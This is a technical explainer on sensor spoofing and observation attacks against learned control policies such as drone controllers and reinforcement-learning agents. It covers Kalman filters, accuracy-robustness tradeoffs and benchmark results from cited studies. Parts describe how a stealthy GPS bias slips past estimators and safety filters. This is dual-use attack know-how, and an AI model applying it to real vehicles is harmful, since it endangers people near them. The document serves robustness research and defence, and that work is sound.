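# Capability and Resilience to Sensor Spoofing in Learned Control Policies

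## What sensor spoofing does to a learned control policy

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps sensor readings to actions. Engineers use such policies to fly drones, steer vehicles and move robot arms. The readings are the policy's only information about the world, so anyone who can falsify them can influence its actions without changing the software. Sensor spoofing means making a sensor give false readings by interfering with its physical input or its signal. For example, a counterfeit satellite signal can shift the position that a GPS receiver computes, and sound can disturb a gyroscope. Researchers also simulate spoofing by changing the pixels or numbers that reach the policy. The wider term "observation attack" covers both physical and simulated interference.

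Policies have become larger, more accurate and more skilled. Researchers have not settled whether resistance to false readings comes with those gains or whether designers have to build it in separately.

### One turn of the control cycle

For example, a drone might have to hover over a fixed point or fly to a target. Its true state is its actual position, speed and orientation. Sensors measure parts of that state, and onboard software turns the measurements into an observation. The policy maps the observation to an action, such as a velocity command, and the motors carry it out. The action and the true state determine the next true state. This cycle repeats many times a second.

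A spoofed GPS signal enters at the measurement. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025), a study of an open-source drone autopilot, writes the GPS reading as a sum of three terms: the reading that the true state would produce, an offset under the attacker's control, and ordinary sensor noise. The sum then goes into an extended Kalman filter, an algorithm that predicts the drone's state from its last estimate and corrects the prediction with each new measurement:

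new estimate = prediction + K × (reading − predicted reading)

The factor K sets how much weight the measurement gets. Autopilots discard readings that are too far from the prediction, but they have to tolerate normal sensor error. A modest offset therefore passes, and each correction adds part of it to the estimate.

*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) describes the next stage in a common design for learned drone navigation. The software compares the estimated position with the target's position to get a distance and a heading, and the network combines these with features from a depth camera. A false position can therefore change the action even when the camera image is accurate. The effect grows near the target. A sideways offset of 3 metres turns the computed heading by less than 2 degrees when the drone is 100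 metres from the target, and by about 17 degrees at 10 metres.

The drone now chooses its actions based on a false position but moves from its true one. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this by giving the policy an altered observation, ν(s), while the environment continues from the true state, s.

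Suppose a drone should hover at position 0 on a north–south line, and at each step its policy cancels half of the reported error. Its position estimate equals the GPS reading, and an attacker shifts that reading 2 metres north. The drone is in place but appears to be 2 metres too far north, so it moves 1 metre south. The reading is now 1 metre north, and the drone moves another half metre south. After a few more steps, the reported error is almost zero and the drone hovers about 2 metres south of its target. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the same effect in a hovering aircraft with a conventional autopilot. The false signal draws the position estimate away from the hover point, and the flight controller compensates by moving the aircraft the opposite way.

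If the offset now grows by half a metre per step, the drone is 29 metres south of its hover point after 60 steps, although the reported error never exceeds 1 metre. Each command is small and correct for the reading, but the movements add up because each step starts from where the last one left the drone.

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that perturbations in control compound along the trajectory. An image classifier's mistake on one photograph, by contrast, doesn't affect the next. The Kalman filter gives the error a second way to build up, since each prediction starts from the previous estimate, which is already false. *SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) therefore distinguishes overt attacks, which inject a large bias and disrupt the estimate at once, from stealthy attacks, which inject a controlled bias and let the estimation error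 build up while evading detection.

### Two ways to train the policy

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. At each step the policy receives an observation and issues an action, and a reward function written by the designer scores the outcome. Training adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode. The sum usually includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … For the drone, a designer might reward progress toward the target and penalise steep tilts and abrupt commands. Training typically runs in a simulator, where the observation matches the true state apart from any noise or interference the designer adds.

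Behaviour cloning trains a policy to imitate an expert, without using a reward. The expert, such as a human pilot or an existing controller, performs the task while a recorder stores each observation with the expert's action. Training then fits the policy to these pairs, for instance by minimising the average squared difference between the policy's action and the expert's. The trained policy tends to respond as the expert did to observations like those in the recording. If the expert always flew with a working GPS receiver, the recording contains no examples of what to do when the GPS position and camera image disagree.

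### Four kinds of corruption

Experiments on "robustness" corrupt observations in quite different ways, and a reader has to know which one a result concerns.

Random noise does not depend on the policy. At each step the experimenter draws an error, commonly from a uniform or normal distribution, and adds it to the reading. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel over time, and a Kalman filter is designed to smooth them out.

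A small worst-case perturbation is the most harmful change an attacker can make to an observation within a budget ε. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, counts observation perturbations among the most extensively studied attacks in its field. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) writes the budget as ‖Δy‖∞ ≤ ε, which means that no component of the observation y may change by more than ε. Within that limit, the attacker might, for example, search for the change that makes the policy's best action least probable.

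A persistent bias shifts sensor readings in the same direction for many steps, by a constant or growing amount. Its size is measured in physical units. *ARMOR* (Dash, Chan and colleagues, 2025) presents a drone controller designed to withstand sensor attacks and tests it with GPS offsets of 1 to 20 metres that last up to a minute. Some theoretical work sets no limit on size. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) limits only the number of sensors the attacker controls and allows any value on those sensors.

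A large physical disturbance, such as a bright light that blinds a camera, removes information. The image no longer resembles any real scene, and the change is too large to be bounded by a small ε.

A policy's resistance to random noise is weak evidence that it will resist worst-case perturbations. In a linear policy with n equally weighted inputs, an attacker who moves every input by ε in the harmful direction shifts the output in proportion to n. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, so their typical effect grows only with the square root of n. The attacker therefore shifts the output 100 times as far as noise does for an image of 10,000 pixels, but less than twice as far for a position with three coordinates. Real networks are not linear, but the comparison explains why a camera-based policy can withstand heavy noise and still fail under a change that a person would hardly notice.

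A proof that covers every perturbation up to ε also covers a constant bias up to ε, but not the 10-metre bias that a spoofed receiver might report. Tests without a proof cover even less, since an attack that picks the worst pixel change at each step may never try a slow drift. The blinded camera fails conspicuously, so a designer can have the drone stop when the image turns white, but that rule gives no protection against a plausible position that is 5 metres wrong. Similarly, radio spoofing uses subtler signals than jamming and is harder to detect, according to *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026).

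The four also differ in physical feasibility. Falsifying a depth image with a worst-case perturbation requires precise changes to many individual pixels, which Jung and colleagues think limits its practicality outside the laboratory. A false GPS position changes only a few numbers, and those numbers enter the network close to its output.

### What the attacker knows, and how to count the damage

The strength of an attack also depends on the attacker's access to the policy. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the policy's parameters and can compute which change to the observation would alter the action most. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, defines the term more broadly as full knowledge of the system, including its training data. Its reason for studying such attacks is that they test a system against the worst-case adversary.

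A black-box attacker has little or no inside knowledge of the policy. Some attackers can feed it observations and record the outputs, while others can only watch it act. To work around this limited access, an attacker can use a transfer attack, which involves training a substitute policy, computing a perturbation with full knowledge of the substitute's parameters, and applying it to the real target. A target may survive this attack because it differs from the substitute, even if it is not robust. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two reasons a transfer attack can fail: the substitute's gradients may not match how the target makes decisions, and the perturbation may fit peculiarities of the substitute.

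A fair comparison therefore holds the budget and the access fixed. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a white-box attacker, an attacker with an imitation of the policy, and random noise under the same ε. Even the white-box figure is only a lower limit on the possible damage, because a better search might find a worse perturbation. Knowledge of the policy is also separate from control of the sensor, so an attacker can drag a drone's GPS position steadily eastward without knowing anything about the network.

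Researchers report the damage in two ways. Attacked success is the share of trials in which the policy completes its task under attack. The drop is clean success, with honest sensors, minus attacked success; some authors divide it by clean success. The two measures can rank the same policies in opposite order, as in this invented pair:

| Policy | Clean success | Attacked success | Drop | Share of clean success lost |
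|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 35 points | 37% |
| B | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 25% |

Policy A completes more missions under attack than policy B, but its success rate drops further from its clean level. An operator choosing between them should take A, which does better however often attacks occur. Someone who wants to know whether A's training made it robust should look at the drop instead. But a policy that almost never succeeds also has a small drop, because its success rate has little room to fall. A drone that drifts at random would show a drop near zero. Neither the success rate under attack nor the drop is much use without the clean success rate.

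Success rates also don't show how a mission fails, since a drone that lands safely in the wrong field and one that flies into a wall are both failures. Dash and colleagues therefore count crashes separately and measure state drift, the average distance between the drone's physical state and the ideal one during the attack.

### Why a safety filter can pass a dangerous action

A natural safeguard is a safety filter, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes as a component that compares each command the policy proposes with defined constraints and modifies or replaces the unsafe ones. Rober and colleagues start from a version that uses a function V, which is zero or positive for every state from which some control can still keep the system safe against the worst disturbance. The filter computes the state that the proposed action would lead to under that disturbance. If V is zero or positive there,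 the filter allows the action; otherwise it substitutes the safest available action.

The filter's calculation needs the current state, but in practice the filter gets an estimate. Suppose a wall stands at the 10-metre mark and the drone is at 9 metres. A spoofed GPS signal puts the estimate at 5 metres, and the policy commands a move of 2 metres toward the wall. The filter computes a new position of 7 metres and passes the command, so the drone hits the wall. The constraint and the arithmetic were correct, but the position estimate was wrong.

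The substitute action can be harmful too. If the false position makes the drone appear too close to one wall, the filter may replace a harmless command with a retreat into a second wall behind the drone. In *SpecGuard*, Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman make the general point that earlier methods for safe reinforcement learning were built for environmental noise and rely on correct sensors.

A filter can do better if it checks more than one state. Rober and colleagues compute a set of states that could have produced the observation, given a perturbation of at most ε, and pass an action only if it is safe from every state in the set. In the example, the filter would block the move if the set ran from 1 to 9 metres. The protection depends on the bound. If ε is set to 2 metres but the actual error is 4, the true position lies outside the set and the filter passes the command again. Tan and colleagues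 show that uncertainty can remain even when the number of spoofed sensors is known. If one position sensor reads 5 metres, another reads 9, and at most one is false, both positions fit the data, so a command must be safe at both.

### Three meanings of capability

Whether capable policies resist spoofing depends partly on what "capable" means. It can mean clean performance, which is the return or success rate when no sensor is spoofed. It can mean model scale, which is the number of parameters and the amount of training data. It can also mean level of skill, usually relative to people, as when a program plays a game better than any human. These often increase together, but they don't have to. A small network can fly one drone very well, and a very large model that handles hundreds of household tasks may succeed at each less often than a small specialist model.

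Greater capability may make a policy more robust to spoofing, or robustness may have to be engineered separately. A policy with broader training has met more situations and can recover from more mistakes, and a large enough model might detect that the GPS position is changing while the camera shows a stationary drone. The argument for engineering robustness is that ordinary training scores a policy on unspoofed readings, so it rewards close reliance on GPS and never penalises it.

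If robustness comes with capability, the drop in success under a fixed attack should shrink as policies improve, even without false readings in their training. A rise in success under attack would be weaker evidence, since policy A in the table succeeds more often under attack than policy B but still has a larger drop. If robustness must be engineered, the drop should stay large until a designer changes something specific, such as the training data, the policy's memory or the set of sensors.

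## Why good clean performance does not imply robustness

The hovering drone of the previous section cancelled half of its reported error at each step and ended up as far from its target as the GPS reading was wrong. A better controller would not have saved it. Let x(t) be the drone's true position, g its goal, b the spoofed bias, and k the fraction of the reported error that the controller cancels per step:

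x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t)

u(t) = −k(x(t) + b − g)

The drone comes to rest only when the reported position, x + b, equals g, which puts its true position at g − b. It ends up there for any k between 0 and 1. k affects only how quickly it gets there, because the distance to the false resting point is multiplied by 1 − k at each step.

With g = 0, b = 5 metres and a start at 0, the drone is at about −3.36 metres after five steps if k = 0.2, and at −5.00 metres if k = 0.8. With accurate readings, the k = 0.8 controller is clearly better. Starting 5 metres from its goal, it gets within 2 millimetres in five steps, while the k = 0.2 controller is still 1.64 metres away. Good tracking requires correcting reported errors quickly, and the controller cannot distinguish real errors from false ones.

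The faster controller recovers sooner after an attack. If the attack stops after the fifth step, the fast drone is back within 2 millimetres of its goal by the tenth, while the slow one is still 1.10 metres away. Summed over all steps, each drone's distance from the goal comes to 25 metres, but the fast drone's peak distance is greater. If a wall stands 4.5 metres from the goal in the direction of drift, the fast drone hits it on the second step and the slow one never reaches it.

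### The most accurate filter is also the most sensitive

Most controllers act on an estimate of the state, so a similar choice arises one stage earlier, in the weight K that the estimator gives to each new reading. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove that accuracy and robustness conflict in this choice. Their system has linear dynamics with random disturbances, and its sensor adds random noise. In one dimension:

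x(t+1) = a·x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = C·x(t) + v(t)

Here w is a disturbance with variance Q and v is sensor noise with variance R. The filter corrects its predictions as the previous section described, with the same K at every step. Al Makdah and colleagues measure its accuracy by P(K), the long-run mean squared error of the estimate, and its fragility by S(K), the rate at which P rises with R. The Kalman filter uses the K that minimizes P.

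They then find that the smallest possible S, when P may not exceed a limit δ, falls strictly as δ rises from the Kalman filter's error to the error of a filter that ignores its sensor. A designer who has already chosen the best K for a given error can therefore lower the sensitivity only by accepting a larger error. This is because a large K corrects the estimate quickly after a real disturbance but also lets more of the sensor's error into the estimate.

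With C = 1, the two quantities are:

P(K) = [(1 − K)²Q + K²R] / [1 − a²(1 − K)²]

S(K) = K² / [1 − a²(1 − K)²]

For a = 0.9, Q = 1 and R = 0.1, they give these values:

| Gain K | Clean error P | Sensitivity S | Error with 2 added to the noise variance | Share of a constant bias that reaches the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.915 (Kalman) | 0.091 | 0.842 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.661 | 1.43 | 0.98 |
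| 0.5 | 0.345 | 0.313 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 0 (sensor ignored) | 5.26 | 0 | 5.26 | 0 |

With unspoofed readings, the Kalman filter's error is about a quarter of the error at K = 0.5. When the noise variance rises by 2, the ranking reverses. The two filters have equal error at an added variance of about 0.48, nearly five times the sensor's normal noise variance, so the Kalman filter remains the better choice under mild interference. The last row shows the extreme case of a filter that ignores its sensor, which makes it immune to spoofing but nearly useless.

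Al Makdah and colleagues also simulated a vehicle that estimates its position from camera images. A controller with the Kalman filter followed the reference path more closely at the usual noise variance of 0.1, but one with a less sensitive filter followed it more closely when the variance rose to 2.5. In a second test, they took the camera's position errors from a driving simulator, in clear weather and in rain. These errors did not follow the normal distribution that the proof assumes, but of six filters, the most accurate in clear weather still lost the largest proportion of its accuracy in rain.

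The theorem covers noisier readings, though, but a spoofed GPS signal typically adds a bias. As the paper notes, its measure averages over all the errors that the noise might produce and does not pick out the most harmful one. The last column of the table shows that a constant bias b shifts the Kalman filter's estimate by about 0.99b, and the estimate at K = 0.5 by about 0.91b. Moving from the first filter to the second cuts the sensitivity to noise by 63% but the effect of a bias by only 8%, because a bias does not average out as noise does. Even that 8% reduction occurs only because a = 0.9 makes the state drift back toward zero. For a drone that stays in place, a = 1, and the whole bias reaches the estimate for any K above zero.

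### What sets the size of the tradeoff

*Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who sees the whole record of measurements and adds the change that most damages the estimate, within a limit ε on the total size of the change. The damage from this attack depends on observability, which is how strongly each part of the state shows up in the measurements. For example, a filter that infers a drone's speed from small differences between position readings must multiply those differences by a large number, which also multiplies the attacker's additions.

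In the paper's simulations, clean and attacked error both rose as observability fell, and the gap between the most accurate estimator and the most robust one widened. The experiments also included a small trained neural network, with two layers of ten neurons, to test whether a nonlinear estimator could avoid the tradeoff, but it got roughly the same results as the linear one. This is weak evidence about large networks, because a linear estimator is already optimal for this problem by the usual criteria, so a network has nothing to gain.

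In a test closer to spoofing, they added a slow wave to the sensor reading, one full cycle every ten steps, to imitate sensor drift. The Kalman filter had the lowest error without the drift, but with the drift, a filter they had optimised against the worst-case attacker did substantially better.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, extend the analysis from estimation to control. They start with linear-quadratic control, which chooses commands for a linear system to minimise a running cost. This cost is a sum of the squared deviation from the desired state and the squared control effort, with weights set by the designer. They add an adversary with limited average power to the usual random disturbances and derive the controller with the lowest cost against both. They then remove the adversary and calculate how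 much higher this controller's cost is than that of the ordinary optimal controller.

Their main bounds assume that the controller measures the full state exactly and that the adversary pushes on the state, as a badly timed gust would. With the other properties of the system held fixed, the extra clean cost is at most proportional to σ²/(γ⁴ν) and at least proportional to σ²η²/γ⁴. In these expressions:

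- σ² is the variance of the random disturbances.
- γ is the price that the adversary pays for each unit of disturbance, so a large γ means a weak adversary. The bounds require γ to be large enough.
- ν measures how well the controls can move the part of the state that is hardest to move.
- η measures how strongly disturbances can move the system while the ordinary controller is running.

A drone gives up little clean performance for robustness if its motors can correct quickly in every direction, but it may give up much more if it responds weakly in some direction.

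These bounds don't directly cover spoofing because their adversary acts on the state. Two other kinds of results do include sensor attacks. In a one-dimensional estimation result, the extra clean error grows as the sensor reveals less of the state. In simulations of controllers that see only part of the state, weak controls and poor observability compounded each other. In another simulation, a cart balanced a pole using a camera that tracked one point on it. The lower that point was, the less the camera revealed about the pole's angle, and the steeper the tradeoff became. The clean performance a designer gives up for robustness therefore depends heavily on the machine and its sensors, and it can be small.

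An optimal design can be fragile even without an adversary. Linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control combines a linear-quadratic controller with a Kalman filter and is optimal for a linear system with normally distributed noise. When a linear-quadratic controller can measure the full state, the loop is guaranteed to stay stable despite a certain amount of error in the model. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that no such margin is guaranteed when a filter has to estimate the state.

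Doyle used an example with only two state variables to prove that a control loop can be optimal and still not be robust. One parameter sets the weight on tracking error in the cost function, and another sets the strength of the random disturbances. If both equal 60, the optimal loop becomes unstable once the actuators respond about 1% more strongly than modelled. This margin shrinks further as the designer puts more weight on tracking error to get better clean performance.

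Doyle's result concerns errors in the model, not spoofing. A constant sensor bias shifts the point where a linear system comes to rest but does not make the loop unstable. The result is relevant here because it refutes the general assumption that a controller that is optimal under the expected conditions must tolerate small departures from them.

### The same dispute among image classifiers

Image recognition researchers have debated the same question with far more data. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate ones. On its fitted curve, fooling a classifier with 80% accuracy takes about a third of the change per pixel needed to fool one with 60% accuracy. The models differed in many other ways, so this correlation can't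 show that accuracy itself caused the fragility.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a classification problem in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Each example has a class y, either +1 or −1, and d + 1 features. The first feature equals y with probability 0.95. The other d features are each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is tiny. Any one of these d features provides almost no information about the class, but their average identifies it more than 99% of the time if η is at least 3/√d.

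With 10,000 weak features, η can be as small as 0.03. An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can shift the mean of the weak features from ηy to −ηy. That change is far smaller than the ordinary variation in any single weak feature, yet it makes the classifier that averages them wrong more than 99% of the time. The first feature remains as reliable as before, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1.

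Tsipras and colleagues use this to show that any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ on such data has an accuracy of at most 19δ under attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean data therefore gets at most 19% right under attack. More data doesn't help, since the limit follows from the distribution itself. A second theorem shows that training a standard linear classifier to minimise clean error gives over 99% accuracy on clean data but under 1% under attack. Minimising the error under attack instead gives 95% on both, because the classifier then relies on the first feature. Ordinary training doesn't produce this robust classifier because the non-robust one is about four points more accurate on clean data.

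Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that real images are not like this. In four standard image datasets, they measured the distance from each image to the nearest image with a different label, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel. Apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images, the smallest distance in each dataset was at least three times the perturbation (ε) that researchers normally allow. In a dataset of photographed house numbers, for example, the smallest distance was 0.094, and the usual ε is 0.031.

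If the classes lie more than 2ε apart, an accurate and robust classifier exists. One such classifier assigns each image to the class with the nearest member. A change of at most ε leaves an image within ε of its own class and more than ε from every other, so the label stays the same. This argument does not apply to the model of Tsipras and his co-authors, because its classes have overlapping normal distributions.

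Yang and colleagues conclude that the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods, not from the data. The robust training methods they tested did much better on training images than on new ones, and dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed that gap for two of them. They acknowledge that their proof shows that a suitable classifier exists but not how to train one, and that it assumes images outside the datasets are as well separated as those inside.

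For a control policy, the equivalent measurement is the distance between observations that call for different actions. A camera image of a clear corridor may differ from one of a blocked corridor by far more than a small ε, in which case there need be no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But if a GPS reading can be biased by as much as 5 metres, a reading of 5 metres could come from a drone at 5 metres, which should fly back to its goal at 0, or from a drone already at 0, which should stay there. No policy that uses only that reading can be right in both cases, however large or capable it is. A second sensor or a memory of earlier readings may distinguish them.

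### A weak claim and a strong one

The weaker of the two claims these results support is that the clean objective does not reward robustness. Ordinary reinforcement learning and behaviour cloning both score a policy on unspoofed observations, so its response to false readings does not affect its score.

Suppose a drone's GPS receiver and its camera both measure position without error during training. A policy might use the GPS position, the camera position or the average of the two. All three policies produce the same actions and the same return, so the return doesn't favour any of them. A 5-metre GPS bias would shift their position estimates by 5, 0 and 2.5 metres respectively. In this case a policy can be robust to GPS spoofing without losing any clean return, but a designer can't tell from clean returns alone whether it is.

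The weak claim holds for any kind of policy, but it does not predict that a policy will be fragile. Training might happen to produce a policy that relies on the camera. Training for robustness can even improve clean performance. Tsipras and colleagues found that training on attacked images improved clean accuracy when they had few training images, although the benefit faded as they added more. Still, a high clean score is not by itself evidence of robustness, so someone has to test for robustness directly.

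The strong claim, that robustness must reduce clean performance, needs extra conditions, and the GPS and camera example shows how they arise. Suppose the GPS error has a variance of 1 and the camera error a variance of 4, in square metres. The most accurate fixed weighting is now 80% GPS and 20% camera. Its error variance is 0.8, and a 5-metre GPS bias shifts its estimate by 4 metres. Equal weights reduce the shift to 2.5 metres but raise the clean variance to 1.25. Any fixed weighting that is more robust to GPS spoofing than the 80/20 one is also less accurate on clean data.

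A policy could instead vary its weights, using the 80/20 average normally and switching to the camera whenever the two positions differ by more than 7 metres. If the errors are normally distributed, unspoofed readings trigger the switch less than once in 500 steps, so it reduces clean performance very little. A 20-metre GPS bias would shift the fixed average by 16 metres, but this rule would almost always reject it. A 5-metre bias would usually not trigger the switch. The theorem of Al Makdah et al. covers only linear filters with a constant gain, so it does not rule out such policies. Experiments are needed to measure how much robust training reduces a real policy's clean performance.

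Even the strong claim does not establish that capable policies are fragile. The theorem compares different filters for one system with one sensor. The best combinations of accuracy and robustness for that system form a frontier, along which improving one means giving up some of the other. A more capable system may have a different frontier. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, better observability reduced error both with and without an attack.

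The scalar filter can show two ways of becoming more capable. In the first, the filter has a better model of the drone's motion, for instance because it accounts for the wind, and the unexplained variance Q falls from 1 to 0.1. In the second, the drone gets a better sensor, and R falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Each row of the table gives the Kalman filter for that system:

| System | Gain K | Clean error P | Sensitivity S | Error with 2 added to the noise variance |
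|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.915 | 0.091 | 0.842 | 1.78 |
| Better motion model | 0.597 | 0.060 | 0.411 | 0.88 |
| Better sensor | 0.990 | 0.010 | 0.981 | 1.97 |

A better motion model and a better sensor both reduce the filter's clean error, and the better sensor reduces it more. But the better motion model lets the filter rely less on its readings, which halves its sensitivity to them, while the better sensor makes it rely on them almost completely. Clean performance alone therefore doesn't show whether an improved policy has become more or less robust to noisy readings. Neither improvement helps much against a constant bias. Even with the better motion model, a 5-metre bias shifts the estimate by about 4.7 metres.

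## Reinforcement-learning policies under observation attacks

Most experiments on this question use simulation, where researchers can corrupt observations exactly and measure the lost return. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) ran some of the earliest in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. They used three algorithms to train neural networks to play four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) from screen images. DQN estimates the return from each action and picks the action with the highest estimate, while TRPO and A3C adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. The tests used only policies that played well, scoring within 80% of the maximum.

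The attacker knew each network's parameters and shifted every pixel by up to ε in the direction that made the policy's preferred action less likely. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 cut the return by at least half in many cases. Small perturbations seriously harmed performance in all four games regardless of training algorithm, although DQN policies tended to lose the most. Perturbations computed on a separately trained policy also worked, though less well. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos, 2017) found such perturbations about ten times as effective as random noise.

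These results show how sensitive the networks were, but not that someone could exploit this by spoofing a camera. An ordinary digital image has 256 brightness levels, and a change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one level, so rounding erases it. Huang and colleagues also tried large changes to a few pixels, which did the most damage for the same total change. In one Pong frame, the best such change added a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. A false object is closer to what a spoofer could physically produce.

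### A decision process with false observations

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities p(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s. In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues add an attacker and a set B(s), which contains every state the attacker may report when the true state is s. They call the result a state-adversarial Markov decision process. Each step has four parts:

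1. The system is in state s.
2. The attacker reports some ŝ from B(s).
3. The policy draws an action a from π(a|ŝ).
4. The environment moves from s, not from ŝ, to the next state s′ and pays the reward for that real transition.

For a drone whose GPS position may be wrong by up to 5 metres, B(s) would contain every state that differs from the true one only in position, by at most 5 metres. Most experiments instead allow every number in the observation to change by up to ε.

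If the policy is fixed, its expected return V(s) under the worst attacker satisfies this equation:

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

This has the same form as the equation for an optimal policy in ordinary reinforcement learning. The attacker's action is the false observation, its reward is the negative of the policy's reward, and the policy is part of the attacker's environment. An attacker can therefore use any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm to learn which false observations do the most damage over a whole episode.

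An attack that considers one step at a time can do much less damage than one that plans ahead. Suppose a drone is flying along an open street. One false reading would make it hover and lose 2 points of reward per step. Another would make it turn into an alley and lose only 1 point, but an equally small falsification there would send it into a wall and lose it 100 points. An attacker who maximises the loss at each step keeps the drone hovering, so it loses 20 points in ten steps, while an attacker who plans ahead makes it lose 101 points in two steps.

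Some attacks use a critic, a network that estimates the future return from each action. But a critic usually estimates how the policy performs with accurate sensor readings, so it can rate a detour as harmless even when further spoofing would keep the policy from recovering.

A policy can fail in this way even without a neural network. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an optimal policy computed for a small grid with a goal and several traps, and stored as a table of one action per cell. The policy reached the goal when its observations were accurate, but repeatedly ran into a trap when an attacker could report a neighbouring cell in place of the true one. In the 2020 paper's three-state example, the optimal policy earns nothing under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns something.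 The random policy is immune because it ignores its observations, like the filter in the previous section that ignored its sensor.

The 2020 paper also proves that the return a policy loses is at most α times the largest change in its action probabilities that any allowed false observation can cause. This change is 0 if the probabilities stay the same and 1 if the two sets of possible actions don't overlap. Here α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × the largest possible absolute reward, where γ is the discount factor. Clean return does not appear in the bound. The bound is smaller for policies that act similarly on similar observations, which ordinary training doesn't require.

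However, the guarantee is weak in practice. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy can lose at most 100 in return, and the bound falls below 100 only if the action probabilities change by less than about 0.5%.

### Learned attackers

Zhang, Chen and their co-authors trained a neural network as the attacker in 2021. It receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation. It doesn't need access to the policy's parameters, but it has to run the policy many times and compute a change for every number in the observation at each step.

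Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, reduced the size of this problem with an attack called PA-AD. A learned "director" chooses which way to push the policy's action, and an "actor" then uses the policy's gradients to find an observation within ε that does so. This makes the learned task much smaller when the observation is large, but the attack requires white-box access. Both methods would find the worst attacker if their training worked perfectly.

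Sun and colleagues compared the attacks on simulated robots that earn reward for moving forward. The table gives average returns for two of these robots: HalfCheetah, whose observation contains 17 numbers, and Ant, whose observation contains 111. The attack budget is ε = 0.15 on a normalised scale, and the target is a policy trained without any defence using PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

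| Attack | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7,117 | 5,687 |
| Random noise | 5,486 | 5,261 |
| Largest change in action at each step | 1,836 | 1,759 |
| Guided by a critic trained to be robust | 489 | 268 |
| Learned optimal adversary | −660 | −872 |
| PA-AD | −356 | −2,580 |

Random noise reduces the Ant policy's return by 7%, the one-step attack reduces it by 69%, and the learned attackers push it below zero, so testing with random noise alone understates the policy's vulnerability. In examples from the 2021 study, negative returns came from robots that moved backwards. PA-AD did far more damage than the simpler learned adversary on Ant, but less on HalfCheetah, where the simpler adversary's search was easier.

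For a DQN policy playing Pong from image observations at ε = 0.0002, the learned optimal adversary lowered the score only from 21 to 20, while PA-AD lowered it to −21, the worst possible score. A policy can therefore look almost perfectly robust because the attacker's search failed to find an effective attack.

### Clean return and attacked return

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues also attacked policies trained with seven methods, so their results show whether the best policy without an attack is also the best under one. The table gives results for the same two robots at ε = 0.15. "Attacked" is the lowest return under six types of attack, which did not yet include PA-AD. The smoothness penalty discourages large changes in action when the observation changes only slightly. Training with a learned attacker alternates between improving the attacker and the policy.

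| Training method | Ant, clean | Ant, attacked | HalfCheetah, clean | HalfCheetah, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,687 | −872 | 7,117 | −660 |
| Ordinary, with memory | 5,696 | −513 | 5,609 | −886 |
| Critic-guided attacks | 3,469 | −672 | 5,241 | 447 |
| Smoothness penalty | 4,292 | 2,511 | 3,632 | 3,028 |
| Learned attacker | 4,894 | 33 | 5,417 | 2,170 |
| Learned attacker, with memory | 5,612 | 716 | 5,766 | 2,485 |
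| Learned attacker, memory and penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 | 6,157 | 4,806 |

The policy with the highest clean return did not rank first under attack on any of the study's four robots. It ranked fifth of seven on Ant and sixth on HalfCheetah. The rank correlation between clean and attacked return is 0.61 for Hopper, −0.14 for Walker2d, −0.21 for Ant and −0.11 for HalfCheetah, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and −1 means one reverses the other. With only seven policies per robot, none of these correlations is distinguishable from zero.

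This comparison is confounded because the policies differ in training method as well as performance. Five of the seven methods were designed to make the policy robust, and the choice of method probably explains much of the variation in return under attack. The study also trained 21 policies with each method and reported the one with median robustness, so the clean returns come from policies selected by robustness rather than by clean return. A better test would use one ordinary method to train policies to different levels of skill, then attack them all.

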